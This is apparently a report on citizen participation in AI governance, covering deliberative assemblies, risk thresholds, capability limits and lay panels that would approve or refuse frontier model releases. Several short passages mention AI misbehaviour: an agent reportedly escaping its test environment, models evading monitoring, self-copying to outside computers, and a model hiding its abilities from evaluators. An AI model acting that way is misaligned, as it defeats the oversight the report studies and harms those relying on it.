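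Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, published in 1969, is the oldest of the commonly used scales. It measures how far citizens can determine an outcome, and it has eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. On the bottom two, officials try to educate or "cure" the participants. Arnstein called the next three tokenism, because people may speak but cannot make anyone act. Most AI panels held so far would be on the consultation rung. The ladder is useful for identifying empty exercises, but it does not measure whether the participants resemble the public or understand the subject.

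Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, separate those questions. Their "Democracy Levels" measure only how much of a decision a company, regulator or other authority has handed over to a democratic process. They illustrate the levels with rules on how AI systems may persuade people:

- **L0:** The authority writes the rules alone.
- **L1:** A public process recommends rules, and the authority interprets them as it wishes.
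- **L2:** The process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **L3:** The authority has no veto, as long as the rules are feasible and within the process's remit.
- **L4:** A condition set in advance, such as the planned deployment of a new model, automatically starts a binding process.
- **L5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes, under a system of checks and balances.

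A company could be at different levels for different decisions, for example L2 for releasing a model and L4 for the rules on how the model behaves. A second set of measures covers quality, including whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether the public accepts the result. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels with a poor process can commit an authority to a bad decision. They place the Oversight Board's rulings on posts at L4, although Meta did not design the Board to represent anyone.

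L1 and L2 differ in what happens when a ministry does nothing. Suppose a panel proposes that AI companies disclose break-ins by their agents within three days. If the ministry does not act, under L1 it has failed its duty to reply on time but the old rule stays in force, whereas under L2 the three-day rule takes effect. A ministry under L2 therefore cannot block a proposal by delaying, though it can still veto one it cannot accept. An elected government might agree to this more readily than to L3.

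The levels fit some real bodies badly. Ostbelgien's council chooses most of its subjects and decides how panels will work, which are L5 roles, but the panels' recommendations are only advisory. The scale also has no separate level for a duty to reply, so an authority that must justify every rejection is at L1, as is one that can ignore the report.

The third scale, from *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), mainly sorts arrangements by who is in charge. It adapts Arnstein's ladder into four tiers: consumer-based, private organisation-led, government-controlled and citizen-controlled. The tiers differ in how much influence people have, how open the decisions are and who is included. In the top tier, citizens' assemblies might oversee the deployment and auditing of AI systems, and communities might own training data through cooperatives. Specialists would still settle technical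 details in fields such as aviation and healthcare.

These tiers are less useful for comparing particular bodies. If a company agreed to obey a citizens' assembly, the arrangement would probably still count as private organisation-led, even though the assembly would have more power than people whom a government only consults. A recommendation that local AI councils start as advisers and gain authority to decide over time is more practical. A sponsor could see how a council behaves before depending on it, but would not be obliged to grant it that authority.

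### The French promise of "no filter"

In April 2019, after the yellow vest protests against a carbon tax, President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of a new citizens' convention on climate would go "without filters" to a parliamentary vote, a referendum or direct regulation. A letter from the prime minister asked 150 people chosen by lottery how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a socially just way. Lawyers helped the members turn their ideas into draft legal texts. But when the convention first met that October, the prime minister told them that their proposals would still have to pass through the government and parliament.

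France's climate convention adopted 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron committed to 146 of them, according to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. He rejected a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and an addition to the preamble of the constitution, according to the blog post *What went wrong with the French climate convention*. Baumann (2020), in *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*, reports that the preamble change had won 76% of the convention's vote.

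Ministers then negotiated over the rest with members, companies and lobbyists. The German broadcaster DW reported that the bill sent to parliament contained fewer than half of the proposals. One member, the architect William Aucant, complained that the government had asked for solutions and then "just picked what they wanted". The convention had wanted to make ecocide, or severe environmental destruction, a crime, but the government reduced it to a lesser offence. Members rated that version 2.7 out of 10, according to the French news site Natura Sciences.

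Estimates of how many proposals survived differ widely. The blog post counted those included in the 2021 bill and in direct executive measures. The climate consultancy Carbone 4 made a later count, and *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) looked at the longer-term results.

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or modified | Not adopted |
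|---|---|---|---|
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention* | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% (18 proposals) | 70% (105) | 17% (26) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the middle column, because a measure can count as partial adoption whether it keeps a tenth of a proposal or nine-tenths. Governments also had more time to act before the later counts. But in every count, at most 20% of the proposals were adopted as proposed, so Macron did not keep his promise in any ordinary sense.

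The convention's results were not binding, although One Project, an American nonprofit that promotes new forms of democratic governance, describes them that way. The president rejected three proposals, ministers rewrote many others, and parliament could amend whatever reached it. The convention also wanted a referendum on adding the protection of biodiversity and the fight against climate change to Article 1 of the constitution, which 85% of its members had supported. The Senate blocked the amendment, so no referendum was held.

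The convention still had more influence than the broken promise suggests. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of its recommendations were new to the established political debate. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations than to vague ones. An AI body would benefit from employing people who can draft rules, though its most restrictive proposals would probably still be adopted least often.

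Giraudet (2022), who observed the convention with other researchers, calls for a stronger commitment structure for what happens after an assembly reports. In practice, sponsors could say beforehand which proposals they can adopt themselves, which need a vote in parliament, and when each vote will take place. Macron's promise covered all three routes, including ones he did not control.

### How Irish assemblies reached referendums

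Irish assemblies had no more legal power than the French convention. Under the Irish constitution, an amendment must pass both houses of parliament before it goes to voters, so an assembly can recommend a referendum but cannot call one.

Ireland's parliament set up the Constitutional Convention by resolution in 2012, with 66 citizens chosen by lottery, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to respond to each report within four months and to give a date for any referendum it accepted. In 2013, 79% of the Convention's members voted to allow same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters agreed in May 2015. A new assembly of 99 citizens, with no politicians, then recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined its report, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66% to 34%.

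Other recommendations were less successful. The government missed its four-month deadline for several of the Convention's reports and never held a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16. Voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidents in 2015. In March 2024 they also rejected two amendments on family and care, which followed an assembly on gender equality. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to support care, but the government's wording only committed the state to "strive" to do so. As in British Columbia, politicians controlled part of the question, and it is impossible to know whether the assembly's wording would have passed.

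The two famous successes concerned single questions that Ireland could settle only by referendum. The issues were familiar, and each had an organised movement behind it, so the assemblies may mainly have reassured nervous politicians that a vote was safe. Few questions in AI policy are like this. A country could vote on whether companies need a licence to train the most capable models, but a referendum on how to test them would be out of date before it was held. The United States has no national referendums, so an American assembly could at most put a bill before Congress.

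### The People's AI Constitution Council

The most developed American proposal avoids both referendums and general regulation by using the government's power as a customer. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a citizen council that would choose among model constitutions, the documents of values and rules that companies train their models to follow. Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. His "People's AI Constitution Council" resembles Rose's idea in name, but has a much more definite job:

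1. A lottery selects 100 people from across the country to serve for two years.
2. Before their term starts, they spend three months learning the fundamentals of AI and then how constitutions shape models.
3. AI companies, universities and nonprofits submit constitutions. So can members of the public who collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
4. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checks the submissions for missing parts and undue risks.
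5. The Council selects three constitutions but does not write any.
6. For the next two years, companies can win federal contracts only with models that adhere to one of the three.

The next Council could keep, amend or replace the selection. If AI capabilities outgrew a constitution before then, CAISI could recall the Council and suggest amendments.

Companies would have no legal duty to adopt any of the constitutions, but federal agencies could not buy a model without one, which would give companies a financial reason to comply. Frazier expects large firms and nonprofits to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend its influence beyond the government. This is plausible, since buyers like a ready-made standard, but he offers no evidence of how many would do so. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a similar approach for cities, combining procurement with audits,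 periodic reviews and ways for residents to seek redress.

The proposal needs a legal act that Frazier does not specify. Congress could pass a law, but he doubts that many Americans would accept Congress's judgment on AI values, and their distrust might extend to a council it created. A president could issue an executive order, but the next president could revoke it. Courts might also block the order. Several blocked President Biden's 2021 order requiring federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, on the ground that procurement law did not give him that much power.

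CAISI's role is a larger weakness. Frazier stresses that CAISI would not select constitutions, but it would help compile the training material, screen the candidates, evaluate the resulting models and decide when to recommend a review. An agency with those jobs could steer the choice without casting a vote, as prosecutors can with a grand jury. A president who disliked the Council could also pressure CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Council would be safer if it could summon its own experts, convene itself and, after reading CAISI's reasons, consider a constitution that CAISI had rejected.

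The choice of constitutions also favours the companies. They already have constitutions or similar documents, while a citizens' campaign would have to write one before collecting signatures. If the Council chose the existing documents of three leading developers, those companies would not have to change anything. Even if it chose three better documents, each company could adopt the least demanding one. The Council could limit this by setting minimum requirements for all three documents.

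A company could also give up federal contracts. Frazier thinks few would, because the business is lucrative, but that depends on how much of a company's revenue comes from the government and how costly the constitution is to follow. It would be cheaper to train one model for federal agencies and another for everyone else, and Frazier explicitly leaves room for models trained to other standards. The citizen council might then approve the values of the model that civil servants use at work but never see those of the model the public uses.

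A model may not follow the constitution its developer adopts. Frazier calls constitutions very effective and cites the good behaviour of Anthropic's recent models, but that behaviour could have other causes. Contracts should therefore depend on the model's test results as well as on which constitution its developer used.

The Council would be at about L4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale for federal purchases, because it would make a binding choice every two years without anyone having to request it. For all other uses of AI, companies would remain at L0. A model constitution governs how a model behaves, so the Council would have no say over how fast companies build more capable models. It would be a good way to give citizens real power over a limited question, but it would not bring about the slowdown Amodei called for.

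### A citizen-run regulator and a British recommendation

AIRA, the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, would give citizens far more power on paper. The unsigned design appears to date from 2023 and draws on lectures that Hélène Landemore gave at Yale, so it may be student work. It has three branches:

- **A General Assembly** of 1,170 people, six chosen by lottery from each of 195 countries, would write rules for AI companies and pass them by a two-thirds vote.
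- **A Governance Committee** of 25 experts, whom the Assembly would confirm, would check compliance and impose penalties.
- **International arbitrators** would settle disputes.

Arbitration would let AIRA operate without each country passing its own AI law, because courts in 172 countries can enforce an arbitrator's award under the 1958 New York Convention. But arbitrators have authority only over parties that have agreed to arbitration, so AIRA would bind only companies that submitted to it. The design assumes that companies would join to look trustworthy, though those planning something the Assembly might forbid would have the least reason to join.

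The Assembly would also be weaker than its size suggests. Each group of members would serve for two weeks, spending roughly the first learning and the second deliberating, and then leave together. Continuity would depend on experts, whom companies would help nominate. The claimed 3% margin of error for 1,170 people representing the world would hold for a simple random sample, but India and Tuvalu would have six members each, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. Equal seats protect small countries, as intended, but mean that the Assembly would not reflect the world's population.

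*Governing the Future* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh's Edinburgh Futures Institute, recommends that the UK government create a "standing citizens' assembly on AI and society", with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. The idea came from a one-day event in March 2026, where several of the 13 tables proposed such an assembly independently. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Because this was a gathering of stakeholders, the proposals are better evidence of interest among people already involved in AI policy than of public demand. The University of Edinburgh also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI, but that finding does not show that they want an assembly.

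The university wrote the recommendations and proposes itself as the assembly's institutional partner. It has expertise in deliberation, but it also does AI research and hosts the national supercomputer, for which the same report requests long-term funding. An assembly that wanted to question public spending on AI would need a secretariat with less at stake.

The report does not specify any powers for the assembly, such as a right to choose its subjects or a deadline for ministers to reply. The government could satisfy the recommendation as written with a well-funded panel that met every year, even if nobody had to respond to its advice.

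## Citizen panels that set acceptable levels of risk

A government could give a standing assembly the definite job of deciding how much risk AI developers may impose on everyone else. Experts would estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and citizens would then decide how much risk to accept and for what benefit. This work is slow and concerns values, so it suits an assembly better than diagnosing a technical failure in a hurry.

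Company executives currently decide how much risk is acceptable. Austin quotes an interview in which Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. Altman has a point, since nearly every country accepts road deaths in exchange for cars. But he didn't say how many bad things, or how bad, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

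### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In the strict sense, a risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm over a given period, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that an AI model helps someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold instead specifies an ability, such as giving a novice working instructions for that attack, and requires extra safeguards once a model has it.

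Capability thresholds are the most common kind in companies' safety policies, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They are much easier to test than risk thresholds. But a company that adopts one still accepts some chance of disaster, without having to state how large.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and several judged their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if it violates its own safety policy, which gives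 companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how the two kinds of threshold could work together. With a citizen panel added at the start, and an invented limit, the process would run like this:

1. The panel decides that AI may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people.
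2. Specialists build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's advice to an actual attack.
3. They work out how capable an AI model would have to be for the risk to exceed the panel's limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down.
4. The company tests each new model for that capability and installs the safeguards before going further.

Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform these decisions but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The risk level a panel set would then serve mainly as a standard against which companies had to justify their capability thresholds. This would give the panel less power than a veto, but few companies now justify their thresholds against any specified level of risk.

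The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some nuclear regulators require numerical risk estimates. With such estimates, a publicly accountable body can define how much risk is acceptable. That body could be a citizen panel or a parliament, though Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice.

### Tolerable risk in other industries

British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Engineers call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Critics think it is vague and makes operators too cautious.

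The public had a small part in choosing these numbers. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inspector recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive publish its views on tolerable risk so that people could debate them. The Executive did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992. But officials had picked the figures, partly by looking at the risks people already ran in activities such as driving.

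The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also consulted the public on its safety goals, for which it compared nuclear power with coal. Under the final 1986 version, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. In both countries, the public commented on an official proposal, whereas a citizen panel would be involved before anyone had committed to a figure.

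The Australian National Committee on Large Dams, an association of dam owners and engineers, normally limits the most exposed person's yearly risk of death to 1 in 10,000 for an existing dam and 1 in 100,000 for a new one. An AI panel could likewise be stricter about models that developers have not yet trained, since changing a plan is easier than withdrawing a product that hospitals already use.

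Most regulators copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues, and many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary far more. The yearly chance of 1,000 deaths becomes unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and above 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The two countries are unlikely to value life that differently. Differences in scope and method probably explain much of the gap, so it is risky to borrow a limit without knowing where it came from.

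Chauncey Starr, a nuclear power engineer who helped found risk analysis, estimated in 1969 that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. A limit based on everyday behaviour such as driving would therefore be far too loose for an AI disaster that nobody could opt out of. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts Starr's view that risk analysis had to take public attitudes and values into account, a discussion largely missing from AI policy.

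Risk limits set for people who live near a plant also mean something different when everyone is exposed. A yearly risk of 1 in a million to each of eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. That could mean 8,000 people dying in separate accidents each year, or a 1 in a million chance each year of everyone dying at once. Many people would consider the second much worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Regulators often set separate limits for individual deaths and for disasters, and an AI panel should do the same.

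The panel would also have to say what its limit covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old limits. If an AI limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each developer separately, ten developers could together impose a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

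### How the voting rule changes the limit

Suppose a panel of 100 has to set a limit on the yearly chance of an AI disaster, and 40 members would accept at most 1 in 10,000, 35 at most 1 in 100,000, and 25 at most 1 in a million. Anyone who accepts a higher risk also accepts a lower one, so 75 members would accept a limit of 1 in 100,000 and all 100 would accept 1 in a million.

| Rule | Resulting limit |
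|---|---|
| Mean of all the members' limits | About 1 in 23,000 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 |
| Highest risk that two-thirds accept | 1 in 100,000 |
| Highest risk that 80% accept | 1 in a million |
| Existing limit of 1 in 10,000, with two-thirds needed to tighten it | 1 in 10,000 |

The same votes produce limits that differ by a factor of 100, depending on the majority required. Ostbelgien's panels, which require four-fifths when they can't reach consensus, would set the strictest limit.

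The mean is a bad choice because the largest numbers dominate it. If the 25 most cautious members had all demanded zero risk, the mean would hardly have changed. If one of the 40 most permissive members had claimed to accept a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the mean would have risen to about 1 in 960. Neither change would have affected the median.

The starting point can affect the outcome as much as the size of the majority required. Two-thirds of the members accept 1 in 100,000, but if the limit is already 1 in 10,000, only 60 of them want to tighten it, so the old limit stays. Companies that had written the existing limit would have good reason to favour a rule that keeps it when a vote fails. A sponsor should therefore fix the voting rule, including what happens if a vote fails, before anyone knows what the members think.

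### What surveys have asked the public

No one is known to have asked a representative sample of the public what yearly probability of an AI disaster they would tolerate. The nearest thing is a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (*New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). The risk of dying on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million. According to the university, experts assess the risk from AI as at least 4,000 times higher.

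In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The arithmetic works if the comparison is between yearly deaths. Aviation causes about 150, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full Dreamliners a day. Nobody has counted 600,000 deaths from AI. The figure is presumably an average over disasters that may never happen, so it depends on the forecasts used to calculate it.

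The survey is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but it doesn't provide a risk threshold. Airlines can count risk per flight, while there is no obvious equivalent unit for a model that runs all year for a billion people. It is also easier to want AI to be as safe as a plane when nobody asks what you would give up for it. An American poll that Austin cites did include a trade-off, and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", though they didn't have to say how long a delay they would accept.

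*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer to what a panel would do. Respondents considered a scenario in which generative AI helps resolve legal conflicts. On average, they rated the severity of the risks at 3.0 and the scenario's plausibility at 3.7 out of 5. They also rated how acceptable the risk was and explained the trade-offs in their own words. Ratings like these can show which uses worry people most, and the explanations would help a panel, but a regulator couldn't use either to decide whether to allow a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

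Survey tools can even rule out the relevant answers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which people used a slider with steps of 1% to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction "in the next decade or two". This measured expected rather than tolerable risk, but the same slider would be useless for setting a limit. Its smallest answer above zero works out to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, at least five times the loosest limit in the invented vote. A panel would need a scale on which each step divides the risk by ten.

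### Tiny probabilities and disputed estimates

Even with a better scale, people would have no feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, students rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Wording also affects people's choices. In a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose a programme certain to save 200 of 600 patients over a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% chose the same programme when its description said that 400 patients would die.

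Some apparent errors in judging risk may be reasonable preferences. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research in which people demanded much more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. It helps explain this that most people think, often wrongly, that they drive better than average. But some also object more strongly to harm caused by a machine. A panel should correct the mistaken belief and respect the objection, and it has days to tell them apart rather than the few minutes a survey allows.

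Briefings can bias panel members, as the framing of the evidence may have done at the 2021 Global Assembly. Organisers could test for this by giving half the members the same facts in a different wording and order. If the two halves chose risk limits that differed by a factor of ten, the panel would not yet have a considered view for a regulator to use.

Disagreement among experts is harder to fix. In a large survey, AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. This may be because they don't know the arguments, or because people who were already worried are more likely to study them.

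A 5% chance spread evenly over 75 years is about 1 in 1,500 a year, which every member of the hypothetical panel would reject. If another expert put the chance at 1 in 10 million a year, every member would accept it. The panel's choice between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million would make no difference in either case, so whoever chose the expert would decide the outcome.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using several outside assessors and splitting a risk into stages. For a biological attack, separate experts could estimate how much AI helps with conceiving the attack, acquiring the material, and producing, preparing and releasing it. This makes it harder for a company to get the total it wants, but the estimates can still be wrong. If five estimates are multiplied together and each is double the true value, the result is 32 times too high.

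Risk estimates also depend on value judgments. Someone has to decide whether a death five years after release counts, whether job losses count, and whether to measure the total risk or only what a new model adds. The last choice is especially tricky because if each company may treat its competitors' dangerous models as part of the background, all of them can look safe while the total risk grows. Citizens should settle these points before experts start calculating. They should also decide how sure the experts must be, for example by requiring the risk to stay below the limit even on the more pessimistic estimates.

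### Easier questions for a panel

A panel can express its tolerance for risk by accepting or rejecting specific trade-offs. Organisers could ask whether members would accept a model that brings a cancer treatment two years earlier but doubles the chance of a week-long power cut, and whether they would still accept it if the chance tripled. After enough such choices, analysts could estimate how much risk members would accept for a given benefit. This is easier for members than naming a probability, but the analysts' statistical assumptions would affect the result, and the method works badly for harms such as extinction, which people may refuse to risk for any benefit.

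A range would require less agreement than a single figure. The panel could set two levels, as British nuclear regulators do, with one above which no benefit justifies the risk and another below which developers need do nothing more. Engineers would argue about reasonable safeguards only when a risk fell between the two levels. The panel would still face the voting problem for both numbers, but a modest error in either would do less damage than the same error in a single figure.

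Red lines are prohibitions stated without numbers. A panel might say, for example, that no company may release a model that can copy itself to outside computers without permission. Such a rule is easy to understand, and journalists can tell when a company has broken it. But evaluators would still have to make judgments about probability, such as whether a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has crossed the line. Red lines are probably best for a few extreme dangers, and ranges for harms that already have a record, such as cyberattacks.

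### Limits on capability, and who would set them

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure.

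According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's plan does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, so the company has shown some willingness to slow its own work. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the principle of a limit, but it is fair given that nobody has set one.

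Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but listed three drawbacks. One is that perplexity measures what a model learns from text in its first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a better text-prediction score than o3, but o3 was more capable overall, by 149 points to 137, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

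Kaplan also objects that a company could make its score look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov makes a rough estimate that among openly available models with the same perplexity, capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier. He doubts anyone can assume the same holds for the leading companies, but if it did, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

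Both companies are arguing about capability thresholds, and perplexity is a less direct measure of harm than most. A citizen panel could say what chance of losing control of an AI system is tolerable, how strong the proof of safeguards must be, and how long people would wait for new medicines to get that proof. It would have nothing useful to say about the right perplexity score, so engineers would have to show that a proposed limit met the panel's conditions. The limits are meant to change as AI and safety methods improve, so a panel that dissolved after the first was set would leave later ones to the companies.

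OpenAI's post says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not say who should make the decision. If the laboratories decide, the leading ones will help choose the point at which everyone slows down. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Its concern may be sincere, but a limit set today could also protect its position.

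If Congress adopted the limits on self-improving AI that Amodei proposes, it could require a regulator to base them on a tolerable level of risk chosen by a citizen panel, and to explain publicly how it derived the limits from that level. People in other countries would still bear risks that an American panel had accepted on their behalf, which is one argument for a global assembly on the pace of AI.

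## Citizen panels that approve or refuse frontier AI releases

A release panel would be a small group of people, chosen by lottery, who apply the risk limit a society has set to each new model. The closest published proposal, *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, would have several lottery-chosen juries working in parallel, including one on safety review, and a "meta-jury" to resolve conflicts. A government could assemble a fuller procedure from other sources.

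| Stage | What happens | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model crosses a threshold that makes review compulsory | A bill in the US Senate |
| Safety case | The developer argues in writing that the model is safe enough | Research on AI safety |
| Independent tests | Outside evaluators check the developer's evidence | Federal and state bills |
| Opposing expert | Someone argues against release | Borrowed from trials |
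| Questions | Panel members question both sides | Borrowed from citizens' juries and drug advisory committees |
| Verdict | Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse | The three outcomes come from a 2023 proposal, and the lay vote from juries |
| Appeal | The developer challenges the decision in court | A draft Senate bill |
| Review after release | Reports of harm can reopen the case | A 2026 research proposal |

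### Building the case for and against a model

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit systems above a set threshold of computing power to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Developers who didn't comply would pay steep daily fines. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods or new tools can make a model more capable without much more computing power. A release panel would also need a trigger based on what the model can do.

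The developer would then file a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects significant disagreement about what makes a safety case adequate, and advises against relying on safety cases until the methods are more robust. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that they cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A polished document would be especially likely to mislead a panel of newcomers, so developers should have to state before testing which results would count against release.

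Several American proposals would supply the independent tests. A House bill would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use (Kornbluh 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). Another, the Obernolte-Trahan bill, would license private verifiers, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner) supports that bill but concedes that nobody can yet say when evaluators have tested a model enough to call it safe. The Massachusetts Senate has also passed a requirement for independent tests, but the state House version lacks it, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

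None of these plans is known to include someone whose job is to argue against release. When a committee advises the US Food and Drug Administration on a new drug, the manufacturer presents its data, and the agency's reviewers then present their own analysis, which is often less favorable. A trial goes further by giving each side an advocate. Oregon has used a similar approach for referendums, and *Election by jury* describes its panels of randomly chosen voters, who spent several days hearing experts and advocates on all sides of a ballot measure before writing a statement for other voters.

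Unlike a ballot measure, an unreleased AI model may not attract opponents on its own, because the people who know it best work for the developer or have signed a contract with the company. The panel's office would have to pay an expert to argue against release and get that expert access to the model. It should also ask the independent evaluators whether they share the expert's objections, since a paid opponent can make scientists seem evenly divided when the opposing argument is weak.

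### Questions and verdict

Citizens' juries usually have 12 to 24 members, meet for two to seven days and work best with one clearly defined question, according to *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022). For example, "Has the developer shown that this model stays within the limit for helping with biological attacks?" would be a better question than "Is this model safe?" because the members would know which evidence mattered.

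Citizen juries have already considered individual AI systems. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) report on a jury in Brussels that discussed using AI to distribute electricity during brownouts. Most people can picture who suffers when power is rationed. A panel deciding on a frontier release might have to judge whether a test would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities, which is much harder.

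The organisers could ask witnesses for short memos before the hearing, as Baobao Zhang planned for an American assembly on AI risk. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Zhang says that members would take surveys to show how much they had learned, but would not have to pass a test before voting. This approach seems right for a release panel too, because a test would favour graduates, and the organisers could learn from the surveys if the briefing had failed and the hearing needed another day.

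The three verdicts resemble the outcomes in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper proposes that a model with no severe risk needs no extra restrictions, one with some dangerous uses needs strong guardrails, and one with severe risks that nobody can confidently reduce should not be released. A panel might give the middle verdict by letting hospitals and universities use a model for three months before general release. It would have to say who checks that the conditions are met, because without checks a conditional approval would soon amount to full approval.

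The committees that review drugs for the FDA only advise the agency. In November 2020, one committee considered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and none of its 11 voting members would accept a single favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it seven months later, and three committee members resigned. Lawmakers creating a citizen panel on AI releases would have to decide whether officials could overrule it.

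### Appeals and review after release

Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A court reviewing a citizen panel's decision could check whether the panel had heard both sides and answered the right question. It should not replace the panel's view of tolerable risk with its own, because the panel's decision would then be only a preliminary step before the judge's.

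A developer whose model is refused should also have to change it before trying again. Suppose 60% of the public would refuse a model after hearing the evidence. A random panel of 24, with members voting independently and the majority deciding, would still approve it about 11% of the time. If the developer could take the same model to three such panels, at least one would approve it about 31% of the time.

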